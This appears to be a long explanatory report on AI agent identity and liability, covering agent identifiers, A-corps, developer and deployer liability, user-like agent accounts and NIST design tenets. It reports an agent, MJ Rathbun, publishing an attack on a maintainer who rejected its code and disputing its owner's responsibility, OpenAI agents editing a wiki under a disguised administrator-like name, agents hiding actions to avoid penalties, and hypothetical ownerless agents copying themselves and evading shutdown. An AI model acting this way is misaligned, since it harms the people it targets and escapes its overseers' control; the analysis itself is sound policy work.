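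The numbers also don't hide her activity from the agent's operator. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, claiming that it collected the addresses of the sites they visited even after they had switched this off. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, one had used the browser for banking and medical research, and the other to research child custody. No court has yet established whether the claim is true, but an operator that collected these addresses could learn far more about Alice than any one shop could.

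The competition objection is that a site can use an identifier to exclude rivals. For example, a large shop that requires every agent to name its provider can admit its own agent and refuse everyone else's. Hiding Alice's name does not prevent this, because the shop is discriminating by provider. Web Bot Auth makes such discrimination easier, since it identifies the operator by design. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that people should be able to see and withdraw an agent's authority, and that they should not be locked into one agent or platform. A disclosure rule does not prevent lock-in if sites can refuse any agent they like.

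Hadfield and colleagues intend verification to be optional and think it could begin without new laws. But a shop as large as Amazon could make it compulsory in practice by turning away agents without a number. Small providers and people who write their own agents at home would then have to register or lose access. People without agents might also have to prove that they are human, a burden Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge.

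Some useful work also depends on software not identifying itself. A journalist might use software to check whether a shop charges people in poorer districts more, and the shop could show different prices if it knew who was checking. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) presents a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research. A compulsory identifier could have a similar effect. A pseudonym would help the journalist only if it did not reveal that the visitor was a researcher's agent.

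Certified delegation addresses more of the competition objection than pseudonyms do, because it limits a shop's right to refuse agents. In return, agents would have to identify themselves well enough for a shop to check their certificates. The certifier is the weak point, because small providers will still be shut out if certification is expensive or if the largest platforms write the standards.

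The case for an identifier therefore depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that reads public pages could remain anonymous and follow the same rate limits as other visitors. A bank could reasonably require an agent that opens an account to show a link to a responsible party. When Alice's agent buys the kettle, the shop already has her name, address and card, so a registry number would add little. It would be more useful for the agent to disclose that it is an agent and who operates it. If the agent started ordering a kettle every minute, the shop could then stop it without closing Alice's account.

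## Who answers for an agent's actions if it is not a person?

In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the proposal. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to an article it had written attacking him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the article accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code only because an AI agent submitted it.

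Anyone could see which agent had done this. It called itself MJ Rathbun, kept a blog, and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where Matplotlib's developers share their code. Shambaugh worked out from the account's public activity that the agent had published the article eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. But none of these records identified a person. In his own post of the same title (2026), Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable, unaccountable" and asked for rules that link agents to their owners and make the owners liable.

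He compares this with a mistake at the news site Ars Technica, where a reporter covering the story used AI and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. Readers knew whom to blame. The reporter apologised, and the site admitted the error. Shambaugh had nobody he could ask to apologise for the agent's article.

About six days after the attack, the agent's owner contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's next post (2026) includes the owner's version of events. The owner called the agent a "social experiment" and ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Most of the owner's messages to it were five to ten words long, and one told it to answer comments without asking first. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the article beforehand, but left the agent running for days afterwards.

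Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without its owner's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He had the agent's GitHub activity but not its internal logs, and the anonymous owner could have invented their whole version of events. In the two more likely cases, though, the owner chose to run the agent and could have stopped it.

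Other volunteers could recognise the agent by its name, MJ Rathbun, and ignore it, but Shambaugh would have needed the owner's name to claim compensation. He had suggested that the owner could prove ownership by posting a unique key on one of the agent's accounts, but this would show only that someone controlled the account. A registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose could have held the owner's name privately, but it would have helped only if the owner had registered or GitHub had refused unregistered agents.

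The agent disputed that its owner was responsible. In a comment on GitHub, it argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an owner can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is a poor argument because an owner can switch an agent off at any time. Shambaugh asked the owner to do so, and the account then stopped posting.

### Counting agents

MJ Rathbun ran on more than one model under a single name, which makes it look like a single agent. Its owner switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything it did. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent read a set of files to find out who it was and what it had been doing. It could also edit these files. One contained the line "Don't stand down", and the owner did not know when that line had appeared.

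If the model and the files both change within a week, it is unclear whether Friday's agent is the one that wrote Wednesday's article. This doesn't affect a search for the owner, since the same person ran both, but it matters to anyone who wants to ban the agent. Deleting its account would not stop the owner from starting the same files under a new name, and withdrawing one of its models would affect that model's other users.

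*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder hypothetical case, set in 2030. A man accepts an offer from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-7 service and a group of small Qwen agents. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and some of the agents use a mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI visits because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the "Claude 6.1-Agent" that approved the connection.

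The number of agents in this story depends on the purpose of the count.

| What to count | Number in the story | When this count is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 18 Claudes and an unknown number of others | Stopping everything that is still active |
| Makers | Five, including MeshBoost | Deciding which companies to investigate |
| Owners or users who gave an instruction | One, as far as anyone knows | Finding a responsible party |
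| Separate sets of goals | Unknown | Deciding which agents a penalty would influence |

Arbel and colleagues call the link from an action to a human "thin identity" and compare it to the rules that require banks to find out who is behind a payment. "Thick identity" means identifying an agent as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that caused the harm.

The argument for thick identity begins with the many decisions agents make that no one reviews. Owners can't prevent every harmful decision, so holding them liable will not deter all harm. A capable agent that needs money or computing power for its goals may avoid behaviour that would make it lose them, whether or not it is conscious. But the penalty has to fall on the agent that caused the harm, because otherwise that agent has no reason to change.

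The weakest step in the argument is the claim that penalties will make agents behave well. As the Hugging Face attack showed, agents that expect a penalty may try to hide what they did instead. People do this too, but courts have centuries of experience in dealing with people who do.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Suppose an accountant named Ben wants to set one up to process invoices for small shops. It would work roughly like this:

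1. Ben goes on record as the owner.
2. He gives the A-corp's digital certificate to an AI agent that acts as its manager.
3. The manager grants limited permissions to other agents.
4. When one of them makes a contract or spends the A-corp's money, it uses the certificate to show that it has the authority to do so.

Without the certificate, the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. The certificate would let anyone harmed trace the action to Ben, who could be liable if he could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the victim would have a claim against the A-corp itself.

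Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to provide thick identity as well. Its manager needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A manager that chooses badly may lose those resources, and its A-corp will eventually run out of money and "die". The surviving A-corps should therefore act fairly consistently and take precautions against being sued. This forecast comes from economic theory and has not been tested on a real A-corp. It also assumes that agents' goals are stable enough for a manager to tell which agents share its own, which was hardly true of MJ Rathbun.

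This kind of legal personality doesn't require treating an agent as a human being. Alice's company is already a legal person. It can own a warehouse and sue the paper supplier, but it can't vote or marry. Ivo, by contrast, has a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart but can't own anything or appear in court. A country could therefore permit A-corps while its companies kept agents out of their staff directories. Arbel and colleagues base their case on deterrence and treat any moral claim agents might have as a separate matter.

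Existing company law is not enough for this. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires a company's directors to be human, so an AI manager could not join the board. Arbel and colleagues also expect that too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, and they consider ways for the law to require them.

### An A-corp with no money or a stolen key

A-corps would deter harm only if they had something to lose. Suppose Ben's A-corp can spend €2,000 on a safeguard that removes a 5% chance of causing €1 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the A-corp can't lose more than it owns. If A is its assets and H is the harm, its expected loss without the safeguard is:

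```text
0.05 × min(A, H)
```

With assets of €20,000, the expected loss is only €1,000, so a manager that cares only about the A-corp's resources will skip the safeguard. The A-corp would need more than €40,000 in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying. If the harm occurs, the victims can recover at most €20,000 from the A-corp, and Ben may owe nothing if he could not have prevented it. An owner could make this worse by regularly withdrawing the profits.

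The law could require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. Insurance policies would need new wording, because many are written on the assumption that a person has made a mistake. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the UK law firm Stewarts, explains that an operator's cover for errors generally requires a wrongful act by the operator. An operator's cyber policy would not automatically pay if its agent attacked another business either. The victim's own cyber policy is more likely to pay, since such policies usually cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what is responsible, but that would not help a victim without insurance.

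A thief who stole the certificate could sign contracts in the A-corp's name and empty its accounts. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with high-level permissions could do the same, or commit crimes that the A-corp would be blamed for. They see this as a reason for managers to be careful, but a customer who has signed a contract with the thief still needs to know whether it is binding. One possible rule would hold the A-corp to contracts signed before it reports the theft. This would give the A-corp a reason to guard the certificate and report theft quickly, but it would also burden an A-corp that had done nothing wrong.

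An agent can also cause harm without using the certificate. It can publish a false accusation without entering a contract, and an agent that breaks into a server has no reason to present its certificate. The certificate would help in such cases only if other businesses required it. For example, if computing providers rented machines only to A-corps and identified people, investigators could trace an attack from the machine to the customer who rented it.

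### Personhood as an excuse

Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist, opposes even limited personhood for AI. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people say that the agent did it, not them. He argues that an agent can produce an apology but cannot bear punishment or repair the damage.

Schiavi would instead require a publicly named "human-of-record" for each agent. This person would set limits on whom the agent may contact and for what purposes, have an absolute right to switch it off, and remain answerable if it exceeded those limits. In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact on the first day. But naming every owner publicly would expose people who use agents for private matters, and a company could name a junior employee with no real power over the agent. Schiavi anticipates the second problem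 by insisting that the person's authority be real.

Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot for misinforming a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, not as an independent entity, and found Air Canada liable. The airline might have had a stronger defence if the chatbot had been a legal person.

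Whether an A-corp would provide such an excuse depends on how much its owner must pay. If Ben is liable only for harm he could have prevented, he can keep the profits from a good year and abandon the A-corp after a disaster. Ordinary companies give their owners much the same protection, but they also have directors and employees who can be liable. An A-corp may have nobody except its owner. This is a good reason to demand more insurance from A-corps, or to let victims claim directly from owners when the A-corp's assets run out.

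Schiavi notes that US states are legislating against AI personhood. Idaho passed a ban in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI. Both laws also cover animals and features of the natural environment. It is unclear whether either law would prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software running it. A ban on personhood also does not settle which human has to pay when an agent causes harm.

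The word "rogue" can obscure human responsibility even where the law is clear. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. He describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it, but a headline about rogue agents draws attention to the disguise instead.

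A term for such behaviour is still useful, because ordering an attack is different from failing to supervise an agent. "Unauthorised action" makes this distinction without implying that the agent has rebelled.

### Developer, deployer and user

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, a December analysis for the legal site Just Security, Rossini (2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop AI models. Suppose invoice-agent-07 misreads an email and tells a dozen companies that the paper supplier is bankrupt, and the supplier loses €80,000 in orders. The supplier could consider claims against the model's developer, Alice's company as the deployer, and Alice as the user.

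| Party | Possible argument for liability | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model had a defect, or the developer ignored a foreseeable danger | Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product, and the supplier can't inspect the model |
| Deployer | The company let the agent email outsiders without supervision | The company may have taken reasonable care |
| User | Alice gave the agent a careless instruction | She may have told it only to process that day's invoices |

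Alice's company is probably the easiest to sue, because the supplier knows who it is and the company chose what the agent could do. UK regulators also think businesses remain responsible for what their shopping agents do, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

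Some lawyers therefore see little need for a new legal category. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents are more like traditional products than people commonly assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he favours targeted changes to existing law because AI's distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

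Liability is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. Negligence, the usual ground for such claims, requires someone to have failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. If Alice's company tested the agent thoroughly and set sensible limits on its emails, the paper supplier might have to bear the €80,000 loss. Under strict liability, the company would pay however careful it had been. That would protect the supplier but discourage some companies from using agents that do more good than harm.

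Claims against developers are less predictable. In Florida, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to Character's AI companion for months, died by suicide. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) reports that a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and found that its makers owed users a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk and could reduce it. But the ruling came early in the case, and the parties settled in January 2026, so it set no precedent. The ruling also concerned the app's own users, whereas the paper supplier never chose to deal with the model's developer. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs to change before AI companies will answer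 for what their systems do.

Developers can also use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. One major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The paper supplier never signed those terms, so it can still try to sue the developer. But if the supplier sues Alice's company instead, the company may be unable to recover its losses from the developer, even if a fault in the model caused the mistake.

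Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish it, because anyone can download and run it. The SC Media commentary *Humans are the real AI risk* argues that more of the responsibility then shifts to whoever runs the model. This seems fair when a company like Alice's runs it, but in the Matplotlib case it would leave Shambaugh with a claim against someone he couldn't name.

Industry guidance does not settle the question either. *Agenti AI*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, compares five documents and finds no agreement on who answers for an agent's behaviour. Microsoft holds the customer responsible for the agent's actions, while Amazon's cloud business assigns final responsibility to whoever assembles the system. The Cloud Security Alliance wants an "Agent Owner" who cannot delegate ultimate responsibility. If Alice's company had hired a contractor to build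 the invoice agent, the company might be responsible under Microsoft's approach and the contractor under Amazon's.

### Several companies' agents in one task

These divisions become less clear when a task passes between companies. Suppose Alice's agent asks a credit-checking agent whether the paper supplier is solvent. The credit-checking agent asks a third company's news-reading agent, which confuses the supplier with a bankrupt firm of the same name. No human chose this combination of agents, and Alice's company may not know that the news-reading agent exists.

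Srinivasan (2026) explains in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* why existing rules fit such cases badly. Product law can treat a company that assembles parts as the maker of the finished product, but it assumes someone chose the parts in advance. Employers answer for their workers partly because they authorised the work, but Alice's company never authorised the news-reading agent. A court could divide the loss among all three companies, but it would need to know what each agent contributed.

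California's ban on blaming AI autonomy might not help much here, because each company can accept responsibility for its own agent and argue that another company's agent was at fault. Observer points out that each party may have a log showing it did nothing wrong, while nobody has a record of what passed between them. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of these handoffs. Shared records like those in the invoice example would help a court trace the mistake, but the court would still have to decide whether the credit agent should have checked the news agent's answer.

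In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make the people who build agents and the businesses that run them liable, including criminally, if the agents hack something. It would not cover the false rumour about the paper supplier, which involved no hacking. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether current US law covers agents acting without authorisation. If it does not, lawsuits alone will leave some victims without a remedy.

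Europe has a gap as well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, but the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Recent debate in Europe also concerns harm that agents cause during testing, before a company has sold anything.

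### Agents without an owner

All these approaches assume that a person or company is responsible for the agent. The law can handle many of an agent's mistakes, but harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control", as The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* puts it. The extreme case would be an agent that earns money, rents its own computing power and keeps running with no one in charge.

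Ownerless agents are a forecast. MJ Rathbun had an owner who could shut it down, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. An ownerless agent would have to copy its model to other machines, or rent access to a model from a provider that didn't check its customers. It would also need a steady income. It might do small online jobs, but other agents would compete for the same work and drive down the price, so fraud or theft could pay better. Nobody knows how many agents could support themselves this way, if any.

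A person might release such an agent deliberately, or it might keep running after its owner dies or forgets about it. If investigators can find someone who released an agent deliberately, there is a strong case for holding that person liable for what it does later, because otherwise people might release agents to avoid responsibility for them. The case is weaker against someone who wrote a harmless program that a stranger changed years later.

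An A-corp must have a human owner, so it would not solve the problem of agents that have none. An ownerless agent could pay someone €50 to pose as its owner, much as criminals pay people to appear as directors of shell companies. The registry would then list a real person who had no control over the agent and no money to compensate its victims. Requiring owners to show real control, or to carry insurance, would make it harder to use a fake owner.

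The need to pay for computing gives the authorities another way to act against an agent. Arbel and colleagues observe that an AI with no computing power cannot run. A court that couldn't identify an owner could still order a cloud provider to close the agent's account or a payment company to freeze its funds. This would work less well if the agent had copies in several countries, since each provider would have to cooperate and a single surviving copy might be able to restart the others.

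Stopping the agent would not compensate anyone it had already harmed. Many countries compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers from a fund that motor insurers pay into. Computing providers could pay a small charge into a similar fund for victims of ownerless agents. The charge would fall mostly on customers who had done nothing wrong, so it would be hard to justify before such agents were known to exist. Providers could also reduce the number of claims by checking who was renting their machines.

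## Should agents have user-like accounts?

A person or company can answer for an agent whether or not the agent has a mailbox. Alice's company could name the head of accounts as owner, buy insurance and log every payment under the name invoice-agent-07. Giving the agent a mailbox and a place in the staff directory, as in the Ivo version, needs a separate justification.

### What Ivo adds

The best reason to create Ivo is that some office software works only with users, or works much better with them. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, an article by the founder of an identity vendor, describes a company that wants an agent to read three folders in Google Drive. The usual shortcut is to let the agent use an employee's access, but Google's read-only permission covers everything the employee can open, including folders that colleagues shared years ago. If the agent has its own Google identity, the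 company can share just the three folders with it, as it would with a new colleague, and set an expiry date.

Here the account gives the agent less access than the shortcut would. The company could instead put a connector, a small program of its own, between the agent and Drive. The connector would check each request against a record of what the employee had delegated, and log both the employee and the agent. Google's sharing settings can't limit access to a particular task or record the delegation. Zitadel considers the two methods strongest together. But someone has to build and maintain a connector, and a small company might reasonably settle for the account.

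Colleagues can also talk to Ivo directly. Someone in the warehouse can ask in the group chat whether the invoice for Tuesday's delivery has arrived, and everyone sees the answer. When Alice is on holiday, her deputy can give Ivo work without needing access to Alice's account. A shared departmental mailbox and a request form would allow most of this too, and the form would make it easier to record who made each request.

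A third advantage is that companies already have procedures for creating, reviewing and closing people's accounts. Davé observes that most companies have nothing comparable for software, only a database of its passwords and keys. A user-like account would bring Ivo under the procedures for people. However, Ivo won't resign, so the company needs another trigger for closing the account, such as an expiry date or the departure of Ivo's sponsor. An agent identity could benefit from the same procedures without a mailbox, since Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for managing staff accounts, as a possible way to create and revoke agents' identities.

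Finally, a user-like account is better than a borrowed one. If the IT department refuses to create Ivo, Alice may give the agent her own password. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their credentials with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one. But Invoice-agent-07 is also better than a borrowed account, so this is a reason to prefer Ivo only where software requires a user account.

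### Lattice's digital workers

In July 2024 Lattice, a US company that makes HR software, announced that it would give "digital workers" official employee records. Its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, said they would go through onboarding and training, and would have goals, performance measures, system access and a manager. Many people in HR and technology objected to treating software as staff. Three days later Lattice said it would not pursue digital workers further in its product.

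Lattice withdrew the plan so quickly that it provides no evidence of how well such records would have worked. The plan also combined several things that a company can adopt separately. An agent identity already provides access to systems and a responsible manager, and a company can track an agent's performance with any monitoring tool. Only the employee record put agents in the same category as staff, and it was the least useful part because such records largely track things agents don't have, like pay, leave and emergency contacts.

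A report can combine entries from the personnel system and the agent registry without turning agents into employees. Managers may reasonably want one list of everyone and everything that works for them, but they don't need Lattice's plan to get it. Microsoft's "agentic users", announced 16 months later, had places in the organisation chart, so the idea of presenting agents as colleagues outlasted Lattice's plan.

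### Permissions that come with the job

Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles". MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that he wants agents to have minimal privileges instead of inheriting their users' privileges. Ivo doesn't inherit Alice's permissions directly, but it gets roughly the same ones if it joins the accounts group.

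An agent's access can also grow after the company has approved it. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, calls this "authority drift" in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. The agent picks up access from each system it connects to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and nobody reviews the total. Kovalsky cites the August 2025 theft of tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent. The tokens carried such broad access that the attackers could take data from more than 700 organisations. The theft is evidence against giving any agent broad access, but Drift's access came from software tokens rather than staff accounts, so the case does not show that user-like accounts are worse than other kinds.

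Someone who favours user-like accounts can fairly reply that least privilege works with them too. Ivo doesn't have to join the accounts group. The company could put it in its own group that can read one mailbox and post in one chat channel.

An administrator's oversight is harder to notice with a user-like account than with an agent identity. Old rules may give Ivo access automatically because it counts as a user, as the test of "all member users" showed. If an administrator forgets to exclude Ivo from one of these rules, it gets too much access and everything seems to work. Invoice-agent-07 gets only the access someone grants it, so if the administrator forgets a permission, the agent's work stops and somebody complains. A company that is unsure of its old group rules should therefore prefer the agent identity.

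### Managing something that cannot be disciplined

Alice's employer manages her through training, a signed security policy, appraisals and, if necessary, a formal warning. The company could do the same with Ivo because its systems list Ivo as a user. Ivo might get full marks in the annual fraud course and still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. A manager who sees the course result may check Ivo's work less carefully.

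Alerts designed for people can miss an agent's misuse of valid access and go off during its normal work. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal activity before adjusting the alerts. The article points out that the riskiest agents are already running during that month.

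The best reply is that the company can discipline Ivo's sponsor. The head of accounts has a salary and a reputation to protect, so making her answer for Ivo's mistakes gives her a reason to restrict its access and check its work. This is a good argument for sponsors, but it applies equally to invoice-agent-07. It also assumes that the sponsor has time to supervise. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov, who says that some people suddenly have over a hundred agents working for them. Spending 15 minutes a month on each of a hundred agents would take a sponsor 25 hours. She would probably approve most of them without looking, so the company would have someone to blame but little supervision.

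### Counterfeit colleagues

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that imitate people "counterfeit people". *Counterfeit People, Tools, and Kami*, an essay on how we think about agents, summarises his argument. Money works because people trust it, and each fake note that circulates weakens that trust. In the same way, society works partly because we trust that whoever is speaking to us is a person with memories, interests and accountability. Until recently, fluent speech was good evidence that the speaker was such a person. Dennett regarded systems that exploit that trust as a kind of vandalism against it.

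The essay extends the argument to business. One startup sells "Thomas", an "AI founder" with a face, a voice and a LinkedIn profile, and says a human identity lets him "build trust" with customers and suppliers. Ivo could have a similar effect by accident. Suppose Ivo emails the paper supplier, "I've checked with my manager and you'll be paid on Friday," and signs it "Ivo Martin, Accounts". The supplier sends another delivery on credit, partly because an accounts clerk who invented such a conversation would risk their job. Ivo doesn't face that risk, and may never have checked with anyone.

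Clearly labelling an agent's account meets the objection that it deceives people. A fake banknote does harm because people mistake it for a real one, which is why toy money is harmless. Dennett himself wanted AI companies to watermark their systems' output, much as banknotes carry marks that photocopiers recognise. If Ivo's emails come from "Invoice agent (AI)", the supplier knows that no person wrote them.

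But the label has to reach the people who need it. The paper supplier can't open the directory to see Microsoft's mark, and some colleagues may not see it either. The company should put the label in the account's display name and in the text of each email, so that it stays visible when someone forwards the message.

Leaving off the label gives the company little protection from fraudsters and leaves honest suppliers misinformed. Fraudsters could learn from the label that hidden instructions might work, but they can already put hidden text in every invoice with almost no effort, without knowing who or what will read it.

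Even a label that everyone sees may not stop people from trusting Ivo too much. The essay describes how the secretary of the creator of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, had watched him program it but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. This is a single anecdote, but she knew far more about ELIZA than anyone could learn from a label. Mechanical names do not always help either. The essay also describes an AI agent that prepared work for another agent, called "cluster", in case "he" wanted it.

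The company can reduce the harm from misplaced trust by stating what Ivo is allowed to do. A line at the end of each email could say that the agent cannot agree to prices, promise payment dates or change bank details, and give Alice's phone number so that the supplier can check these things with a person. The company should also leave out the surname and photograph, because they encourage the wrong kind of trust and don't help Ivo do its work.

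### Do agents need a new category?

Some people think this debate makes agents seem more novel than they are. Zitadel argues that companies need only authentication, authorization and accounting, three ideas that network engineers wrote down in the 1990s. Accounting means recording who did what, which companies often did badly because people work slowly enough for investigators to piece events together afterwards. According to this view, agents make poor record-keeping more harmful but do not require a new discipline. Even a service account is acceptable as long as only one agent uses it.

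NIST describes agents' problems with credential sharing, long-lived keys and excessive access as the same ones identity management has had for decades, and recommends building on existing standards. According to FedScoop, US agencies' security programmes already provide much of the framework that AI agents need.

SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, sees a larger change. On its blog, it interprets NIST's project as a sign that the US government sees agents as "a new class of digital actor", not an extension of existing automation. The company submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to NIST in April, and it wants NIST to compare ordinary OAuth delegation with a design in which agents carry credentials that contain their permissions. SpruceID builds such credentials and Zitadel sells identity management software, so each company has a commercial interest in its own answer.

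The two sides are closer than they sound. Zitadel acknowledges that standard service-account practice does not trace each grant of authority to a specific task and to whoever authorised it, and says that agents need this. Its example of a good log entry even includes the following line:

```text
actor_type = agent
```

So the sceptics' own design records agents as a separate type of actor, which is useful for more than logging. When a new kind of prompt injection appears, Alice's company will want to find every agent that reads email from outside the company, and it can't do this quickly if its records list them all as "service accounts" or "users".

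Bradshaw argues that an agent needs a named sponsor, a limited mandate and a declared level of autonomy as well as a credential. A sceptic could answer that a well-run company already records the owner and purpose of important software. The level of autonomy is harder to fit into existing records, because a backup program never has to decide whether to ask someone before acting. For Ivo, the company would have to list the actions it may take without asking, and enforce that list.

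The sceptics are right that most of the necessary tools exist. But their position depends on companies using these tools properly, which many have failed to do for decades with people and ordinary programs. The vendors haven't finished the work either. Zitadel admits that its current product doesn't separate delegation from impersonation, and that the audit trail records when Zitadel issues a token but not each action the agent then takes.

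### What NIST asks for

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues left the sceptics' question open, asking the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and which existing standards might need to change. They were clearer about separating agents from people, as one of the project's aims was to let access systems distinguish between agent and human identities. The project also aimed to link each agent to specific users, log its actions under its own identity, and track the prompts and data that influenced it.

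The paper covered only agents inside organisations, where the employer has some control over both the agent and the systems it uses. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST has since decided to include consumer uses, according to Biometric Update.

NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its work on digital identity. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has published a summary of the responses, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether new standards should be evolutionary or revolutionary, and that more of them favored evolutionary standards.

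This is encouraging for the sceptics, but it doesn't measure support for user-like accounts. Someone can favour building on existing standards and still want to keep agents out of the staff directory. The respondents also chose to take part, and those who sell products based on current standards have a reason to defend those standards.

NIST's ten design tenets are a better guide to its position. Booth (2026) published them on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with two colleagues from NIST and one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The table applies Biometric Update's condensed version of the tenets to the invoice agent.

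| Requirement | Meaning for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Each agent is an accountable identity in its own right | No shared service account |
| The identity is distinct from the people and systems it works for | No use of Alice's login |
| The agent is traceable to whoever launched it | A record of the person who started it |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | Permission to pay one invoice, which soon expires |
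| People become involved when the stakes rise | A second approver for a new supplier |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Rules enforced outside the model |
| A tamper-evident record covers the agent's actions | A log that the agent cannot alter |

The requirement that most directly separates agents from people is that an agent's identity be distinct. An agent therefore can't borrow a person's account, but it can still have a mailbox. Ivo could meet the requirement if the company recorded Ivo's account as an agent's, let no other agent use it, and used Alice's name only for Alice's own actions. Traceability would then link the agent to a person without treating them as the same actor.

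Involving people also depends on telling them apart from agents. If the agent can use Alice's password or passkey, it can approve its own request, and the log will record that Alice approved it. Forrest, whose company sells face checks, proposes checking for a live human face, which the agent can't supply. Sending approval requests to a device that the agent can't reach would be less intrusive.

The tenets are meant to work together. For example, in a "confused deputy" attack, someone tricks a program into using its powers to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves, as Alice could with svc-finance. NIST's defense combines delegation, least privilege, a separation between policy and the agent's decisions, and deterministic access decisions, in which fixed rules always produce the same result for the same request. A separate account for Ivo would provide only part of this protection.

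Current technology does not fully meet every tenet, and NIST described some of the gaps in August. One is that it is hard to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's login. The FIDO standards body is in the early stages of developing login credentials for agents that would be tied to a user's identity. There may also be no standard yet for when an agent should ask a person for approval, and asking too often leads to approval fatigue.

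NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in company and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide with examples built from commercially available products. Until then, companies will have to judge for themselves whether a product meets the tenets.

### A decision procedure for the invoice agent

The company can decide separately for each system the agent uses:

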